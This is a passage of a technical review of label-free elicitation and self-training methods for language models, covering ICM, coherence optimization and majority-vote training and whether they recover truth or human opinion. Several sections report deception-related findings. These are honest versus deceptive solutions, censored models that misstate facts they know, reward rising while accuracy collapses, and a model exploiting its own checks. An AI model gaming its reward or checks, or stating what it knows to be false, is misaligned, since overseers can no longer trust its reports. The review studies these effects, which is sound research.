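Wen and colleagues argue that internal coherence maximization (ICM) addresses this problem because it also requires the model to predict each label from all the others. They tested it on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. ICM labelled 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task, and they used those labels to prompt or fine-tune the same model. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of CCS and of training on outside labels.

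| Task | Source of the test answers | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this school mathematics solution correct? (GSM8K) | Worked solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | The benchmark's answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | Majority vote of four people | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | The authors' own profiles | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

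The mathematics result can't separate the two policies, because people who check a school mathematics solution carefully also reach the right verdict.

The Alpaca result directly measures agreement with human opinion. A policy that always predicted the majority vote would score 100%, and a truthful policy would lose points whenever the majority preferred a false reply. The outside labels for Alpaca came from one person per example, so ICM's lead shows that it predicted the majority better than training on single opinions did.

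Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure how well replies fit a model of preferences, not whether they are true.

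TruthfulQA comes closer to a direct test because its questions target false beliefs. A model that gave the popular wrong answers would score far below 90.9%. But the result doesn't rule out imitation of well-informed people, since a person with internet access scored 94% in the original study.

The test also leaked some correct answers. ICM checks for contradictions between labels and repairs them. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the TruthfulQA version of this check relied on the answer key. It forced two answers to the same question to have the same label if they were both true or both false. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The first three are obviously wrong because they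 are capitals. Once the model rejects them, the check forces it to reject Saint Petersburg, which is also wrong, even if it would otherwise have accepted that answer.

The leak probably doesn't explain most of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without the check. But 90.9% still overstates what the method can do without outside information.

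### A task where models beat people

The blog task gives the best evidence that a label-free method can outperform human judgement. Wen and colleagues hired five people to read pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guess which was which. They were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, while ICM was right on about 80% of the full test set. A policy that imitated these people would have scored about 60%, so ICM's higher score is evidence against imitation.

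People did badly on the blog posts because they couldn't find the relevant clues, whereas in the SmartVault a convincing image leads everyone to the same false conclusion. The posts also have no widely repeated wrong answers for a model to copy. Pretraining data includes a lot of text whose writers mention their own gender, so the pretrained prior contains evidence about the true answer.

The advantage over people may also have little to do with the search for coherence. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the task, the pretrained model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original study. They suspect that a difference in prompt format explains part of the gap. When they reran ICM on this task with the original code and settings, label accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

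Unlike the earlier test with poems about the sun, the blog task works because the pretrained model already associates features of a person's writing with their gender.

### How much does coherence contribute?

Shrivastava and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets. In one, they put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which show the task's format but give no information about the answers. Depending on the dataset, this closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Another method, which uses the model's own predictions as examples and repairs contradictions between them, closed 83% to 100%.

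If random labels can provide most of the improvement, the model must already lean towards the correct answers once it recognises the task. These datasets therefore provide little evidence about which policy a search for coherence would lead to when a rival set of answers is more probable than the correct one.

ICM's labels are useful for more than their accuracy. Wen and colleagues made equally accurate sets of labels with errors in random places, and these produced worse results. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. But if that understanding included a popular mistake, labels that fit the mistake would have the same advantage.

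Whether label-free methods matched training on outside labels also depended on the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 percentage points. Most of the label-free methods they tested gained nothing or got worse, though they didn't test ICM at this size. We would expect this if correct labels keep adding outside information while a model's own labels mainly bring out what it already knows.

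Qiu and colleagues tested coherence optimization itself on school mathematics, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of 100 runs, the model answered 100 questions and revised its answers over 40 rounds. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. On questions outside the search, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. What people would say matches the truth on these questions, so the improvement could have come from either a policy of answering truthfully or a policy of saying what people would say.

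### The same objective can recover opinions

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that used ICM to predict people's opinions. The researchers put a persona in the prompt, such as a person from a particular country, and ICM labeled how that person would answer. One of the four datasets, GlobalOpinionQA, consists of survey questions. ICM's labels worked as well as the real answers when the researchers used them as examples for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

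On the survey questions, the method improved predictions a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made them worse for Brazil. As in Wen and colleagues' test, coherent labels worked better than equally accurate but less coherent ones.

The experiment shows that high mutual predictability isn't specific to truth. With one prompt, ICM finds answers that match TruthfulQA's answer key, and with another it finds the answers people in Jordan give pollsters. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' prediction that a model's representation of other people's beliefs would also pass stronger consistency tests. The experiment can't show whether ICM would produce true answers rather than common opinions, because the prompt asked for opinion.

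### Competing with a more noticeable feature

Both kinds of test make it fairly clear to the model what to look for, and nothing in the data competes with it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that do contain something competing. Instead of ICM, it uses bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model's predictions back as examples and had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. It also tests CCS and several other probes.

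In one dataset, the model has to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which an unsure user mentions a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. The added sentence lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

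This test can separate truth from a person's stated view, and its result is mixed. A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time. If a method normally gets 80% right and follows the professor on a third of the problems, its accuracy falls to 70%. A loss of about 10 points therefore suggests that the method followed the professor on a substantial minority of the problems. The test covers only opinions stated in the prompt, whereas a common misconception influences the model through its training text.

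A second dataset, LIAR, contains political statements labelled for factual accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the activations. On a third dataset, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. Most methods, including these probes, responded at least as much to how toxic the comments were as to how explicit they were.

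The LIAR result shows that a label-free method can miss the truth even when prompted for it, but not that the method imitates people. The methods would give similar answers whether they imitated a partisan who calls every statement from their own side correct or sorted the statements by topic and tone. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to know how actual partisans judge each statement.

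### Questions with no answer the model can know

Canavan and colleagues also studied what happens when a question is too hard or too vague for the model. They simulated this by mixing mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the value judgements intermediate scores.

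The researchers measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from mathematical claims. This share would be 100% if every political claim got the same middling score, and 50% if the method treated both kinds of claim alike. It was below 60% for every label-free method. If the average scores for the two kinds of claim were equal, the variance for political claims was more than two-thirds of the variance for mathematical claims.

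Some probes failed because they learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting failed in a way that looks more like imitation. It ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The search seems to have settled on the persona of one kind of writer and presented that writer's opinions as facts. But value judgements have no agreed true answer, so the experiment can't compare this policy with a truthful one. It also doesn't cover factual questions that are merely too difficult.

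Another test asked the methods to recognise sequences of computer commands that download and run malicious software, after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. None of the label-free methods reached an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, scored 0.87 on the larger of two models. The test included no human judgements to imitate, but it suggests that a few reliable labels from an easy task can help more than many unlabelled examples from the task of interest.

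These failures would be hard to notice in practice. People would use a label-free method mainly when they lack correct answers, so they couldn't check whether the model had found the truth, a political leaning or a professor's opinion.

### Detecting deception without understanding it

In Qiu and colleagues' earlier test with hard math problems, honest solutions gained more than deceptive ones when a very small model scored related solutions together. The test could distinguish honest work from prompted deception but not truth from human imitation, because none of the solutions reproduced the mistakes that people typically make.

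Adding such solutions would require some care with the measure. The gain is the number of bits saved by encoding the answers together instead of separately, and it can favour true answers even when popular ones are more coherent overall. The two-persona example from the last section shows this. In the original version, the truthful persona's answers were more predictable than the ordinary human's, and in the swapped version they were less so. For 10 questions on which the popular answer is false, the code lengths are:

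| Answers | Encoded separately | Encoded together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, original version | 18.89 bits | 4.84 bits | 14.05 bits |
| Popular, original version | 4.54 | 3.37 | 1.17 |
| True, swapped version | 25.56 | 6.54 | 19.02 |
| Popular, swapped version | 2.69 | 1.67 | 1.02 |

Coherence optimization would select the popular answers because they take fewer bits in total, even though the true answers gain far more in both versions. The true answers gain more because they come from a rare persona. Each answer is surprising alone, but the first few make the rest easy to predict. The same applies to any rare group whose members give the same unusual answers, even if those answers are wrong. Comparing gains can therefore expose a deceiver whose answers don't fit together, but a large gain isn't a reliable sign of truth.

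### Models that know what they are trained not to say

In most of these experiments, researchers had to add the false answer themselves, but some models already give false answers that they appear to know are false. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to avoid or misstate facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models sometimes give the correct facts when asked repeatedly, so they must have learned them.

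Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 censored topics. They kept the questions that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the main test. GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention, and another model checked them. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

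The smaller of two Qwen3 models gave 26% of the censored facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Those examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them before fine-tuning. Prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every false answer.

Several of the successful methods probably work by disrupting the censorship rather than by promoting honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat about other subjects was enough to make answers more truthful, and so was fine-tuning on a general chat dataset. Another effective method dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which a censored Chinese AI gives an evasive reply and an "Unbiased AI" then responds. The model wrote a largely truthful reply for the "Unbiased AI", though it gives false answers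 in an ordinary chat.

Models could also recognise their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged it nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model to confess to its own inaccuracies was less reliable, and the smaller Qwen3 model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. If we define a model's belief as what it says when nothing pushes it to deceive, it is hard to say what these models believe, because they affirm a claim when answering a question and reject it when grading the answer.

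The study clearly separates what a model knows from what its developers trained it to say, but it can't tell truth from ordinary human opinion. A well-informed person outside China would state the same facts, and GPT-4.1-mini learned them from text that people wrote. So a model that switches from censored answers to correct ones may be reporting its own beliefs or imitating an uncensored writer.

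Casademunt and colleagues didn't try ICM or coherence optimization on these models, but their questions would suit such a test. Researchers know both the correct facts and the censored answers, the two differ, and the models have learned both. The prompt format would probably matter a great deal, because the same model makes censored answers likely in a chat and true ones likely in a document about an unbiased AI. The researchers' choice of format would therefore set the prior from which a search for coherence starts.

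## What happens when self-training runs for a long time?

A preference for short descriptions determines which policy a search favours, but a real run can end on a different one. The convergence theorem for Gibbs sampling applies to an endless run. In the sauce and two-persona examples, a finite run could stay on a less coherent policy, especially at high β.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they keep β moderate and recommend stopping early. When they call the search tractable, they mean that each redraw takes little compute and that their runs reached coherent policies in a reasonable number of rounds.

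### Forty rounds of school mathematics

In the 100-question runs from the last section, a small Llama model's average accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) rose from 24.86% to 35.58% over 40 rounds. In this version, which worked best, the model used 25 of the current answers as examples in each round and redrew the other 75. When the prompt kept 85 answers and the model redrew only 15, accuracy reached 27.72%.

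In the best version, each run's highest accuracy averaged 45.90% and came near round 20 on average. But choosing each run's best round favors rounds that scored high by luck. If a run never improved, and each of its 100 answers had an independent 35.6% chance of being correct in every round, the best of 40 rounds would still average about 46%. Real runs are less random, because answers persist between rounds and easy questions stay easy, but luck could explain much of the difference between 35.6% and 45.90%.

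The average best round, round 20, is also misleading, because the average would be about the same if the best round were equally likely to fall anywhere. The reported standard error implies that the best round had a standard deviation of about 16 rounds across runs, compared with about 11.5 if every round were equally likely. Many runs must therefore have peaked near the start or the end.

A later rerun separated the two ways of calculating a peak: averaging all the runs and then picking the best round, or picking each run's best round and then averaging.

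| Questions | Start | Round 40 | Best round of the average run | Average of each run's best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in the search | 23.3% | 44.9% | 45.7% | 56.2% |
| 200 outside it | 30.5% | 38.1% | 39.3% | 46.6% |

The two peaks differ by 10.5 points on 100 questions and by 7.3 points on 200. That drop is close to what we would expect if the difference were due to luck, since chance differences shrink by a factor of about 1.4 when the number of questions doubles. The rerun also ended about 9 points higher than the original experiment, although Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as the same.

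Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% for it on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring differ, but it suggests that the search mainly recovered accuracy that the starting prompt had not brought out.

### Keeping a run near its starting point

The runs above included a safeguard. In preliminary runs without it, accuracy varied much more, and some runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the search amplified noise from the early rounds, because each poor answer became an example for the next.

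Their solution was to anchor the search to its starting point. The model redraws an answer using the current examples half the time, on average, and the original prompt the other half. For example, suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 99% given the current examples but only 20% given the original prompt. Anchoring reduces its probability to about 60%, so the run has a good chance of replacing it.

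An anchored run no longer samples policies in proportion to 2^(βχ), so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to it. Anchoring also pulls the answer to every question towards the one the model gives without help, which may be a popular mistake. In the earlier two-persona example with 100 questions, a run that has reached the truthful persona at β = 1 would give true answers only about 58% of the time once anchored. That is roughly the share required to sustain that persona, so chance variation would soon return the run to popular answers.

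### Too much coherence

Qiu and colleagues also measured how similar the texts were in the earlier run, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's science answers took on the style of its emotional ones. They call this setup "lightly cherry-picked". Similarity within each group rose and then levelled off, while similarity between the groups kept rising. The emotional answers hardly changed, even though they were only 4 of the 16, so the answers did not converge on the more common style.

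Qiu and colleagues describe two ways to over-optimize coherence. First, the prior may differ slightly from what developers want, for instance if developers want readable answers but the prior rewards something else. Qiu and colleagues expect a small difference to do little harm to accuracy, though readability could disappear completely. Second, the search may cover too many questions on a subject that the training data barely mention. As noted earlier, the loss of accuracy has no limit in that case.

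Their argument that small differences do little harm relies on a bound that changes gradually with the prior, but the winning policy can change abruptly. If the true answers take 100 bits and the popular ones 101, a shift of 2 bits in favour of the popular answers reverses the order, and a search at high β then favours them almost exclusively.

The proposed remedies are to stop when quality starts to fall, search over fewer questions, or lower β. Someone has to measure quality to decide how far to take any of these. People can judge readability, but the owner of the SmartVault can't judge accuracy. An owner who stops the run when the model's answers start to look wrong could be stopping it as it moves from human opinion towards the truth.

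### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-training as sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability towards responses it already rates highly. In their main version, the rating is the log-probability that the original model gives to a whole response. If training maximises this rating but also penalises departures from the original model with weight k, the ideal result is

P_new(response) ∝ P_original(response)^(1 + 1/k)

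With k = 1/3, the power is 4, so three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 87%, 11% and 2%, whichever one is correct. This resembles raising β in coherence optimization, but it sharpens the distribution over responses to each question separately.

Sharpening can still improve a model, because scoring a response is easier than finding the most probable one. Huang and colleagues had seven models generate 50 responses per question and pick the most probable. This often gave better answers than the usual method of choosing the most probable next word at every step. They also proved that if a method only samples and scores responses, it needs more samples when the best response is rarer. If that response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a model has to generate about 1,000 responses to expect to see it once.

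The most probable response does not always contain the most common answer. Suppose 1,000 different solutions lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.05%, while one wrong solution has probability 1%. A majority vote selects the correct answer, which has a total probability of 50%, but sharpening whole responses selects the wrong solution.

### The generation-verification gap

How much a model can gain from self-training depends on how well it judges answers compared with how well it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this difference the generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap*. To measure it, they have a model generate and grade many answers, then calculate how much accuracy improves when they keep only the answers it graded highly. If 60% of all answers are correct and 70% of the kept ones are, the gap is 10 points.

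The gap was almost zero on factual questions. The largest Qwen2 model tested, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers improved accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. A model that can't answer a factual question usually can't recognise the correct answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, though smaller models gained nothing.

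Common misconceptions are mostly factual errors, so these results suggest that grading its own answers would rarely help a model correct them. But Song and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they didn't test misconceptions separately.

Repeating the process on school mathematics shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers and so converged on common wrong ones.

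### Gains followed by collapse

Training on majority votes goes through a similar cycle. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives its probability towards 100% if the majority stays the same and every update strengthens it. For example, if each round doubles the odds of an answer that starts at 40%, its probability reaches about 96% after five rounds, whether or not it is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

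He et al. then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked at least as well as training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned five kinds of reward based on votes or confidence, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 training steps.

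The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty at each word led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting.

To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in its original answer. Two wrong answers became correct and one correct answer became wrong.

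Training a model on wrong answers to some problems can help it solve others. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where its most confident responses were mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems. These two weren't typical, since they were the ones the model had corrected when it trained on them directly.

### Wrong majorities

In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), majority voting made the same small Qwen3 model answer "1" to almost every problem. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose answer is 1.

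*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the share of majority labels that were correct fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. In a test of the cause, leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable. Identifying the wrong labels requires knowing the correct answers, so this method helps diagnose the collapse but can't prevent it when those answers are unavailable.

Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that go wrong by chance from votes that go wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the majority vote is correct about 41% of the time with 5 samples but only 21% with 65. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered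 small models' accuracy on most of a set of hard science questions.

Encouraging a model to explore doesn't necessarily help either. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their ranking. It can keep the correct answer from disappearing, but can't make it the majority answer if it starts in the minority.

Collapse may affect what a model reports more than what it can work out. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that had collapsed on mathematics after majority-vote training did about as well as before on tests of programming and general knowledge. Their reasoning stayed mostly intact, but they gave the same wrong result as their final answer. This matches the earlier example in which a model worked out the correct amount of sugar and then answered 0. Such a model isn't truthful even in the narrow sense, because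 its answers no longer match its conclusions.

### Why the number of problems matters

Sharpening one question at a time doesn't explain why a model would give every question the same answer. He et al. found a clue when they varied the number of training problems over a fixed 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Even when the model trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority votes were wrong, it improved on other mathematics tests.

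Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another, such as a preference for a certain number, that pushes every answer in the same direction. When there are more problems, each one gets trained on less often, so the separate answers take longer to settle. The shared parameter is updated on every problem, so it doesn't slow down. If it grows enough before the separate answers settle, it overrides them.

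For yes-or-no answers and votes of three samples, a problem's preference for its favoured answer grows at an average rate proportional to

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of that answer. F is highest, at about 0.096, when p is 79%. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when the number of problems exceeded roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² · ln[0.096 / F(p)])

where λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer and p is the probability at the start. Suppose λ is 0.1. A model that starts at 62% on every problem then collapses with more than about 500 problems, while one that starts at 75% can handle about 10,000. Above 79%, a small shared preference shrinks instead of growing, however many problems there are.

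Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction kept the network from collapsing, and restoring it made the network collapse again. But predictions calculated from the network before training were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Rewarding a more even mix of answers stopped the network from giving the same answer for every input, but another shared direction became dominant and accuracy still fell.

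*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also examines whether errors in majority-vote rewards push the model in the same direction across a batch of problems. If they do, they add up, but errors that push it in different directions can largely cancel out.

### Ways to prevent collapse

One remedy, used in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, is to exclude the words of the final answer when updating the model, so that training reinforces only the reasoning before it. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on correct labels. But the vote still determines the reward, so training can still reinforce reasoning that leads to a popular mistake.

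Other methods add a check. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the most common answer only if the proof checker Lean verifies it. If the check is inconclusive, the method discards that answer and bases the reward on the remaining ones. This prevents an unverified majority from reinforcing itself, but it works only for questions that can be stated formally.

He et al. had a model check its own work on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Checking such an expression is much easier than finding one. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checks and its verdicts became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A model's own judgement can therefore support longer training when answers are much easier to check than to find. But on a question about a popular misconception, the model may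 make the same mistake when it checks its answer as when it gives it.

### Uniformity or human opinion?

No model drifted measurably towards human opinion in the majority-vote or confidence runs reported here. When training failed, the models produced uniform answers, very short responses or repetition. But most of these runs used mathematics problems, which rarely have a popular wrong answer, so the runs could hardly have shown this drift.

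The closest case is the bootstrapped prompting in the last section, which ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. That run moved towards one group's opinions, but on value judgements with no agreed true answer. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will increasingly tell people what they want to hear, because developers train them on human feedback and the models' answers enter later training data. That process differs from self-training because it includes human approval.

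Sharpening leads to a testable prediction. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about common misconceptions. On 700 of them, it gives the true answer 60% of the time, and on the other 300 it gives the popular false one 60% of the time. If training sharpens each question separately, accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, but all 300 popular mistakes become permanent.

That result could change if a single shared parameter moves all the answers towards either truth or popular opinion. The 700 questions could then move the answers to the other 300 towards the truth. If the numbers were reversed, the model could end up giving the popular answer to every question. Testing this would require a long self-training run on such questions, with separate counts of true answers, popular mistakes and other errors.
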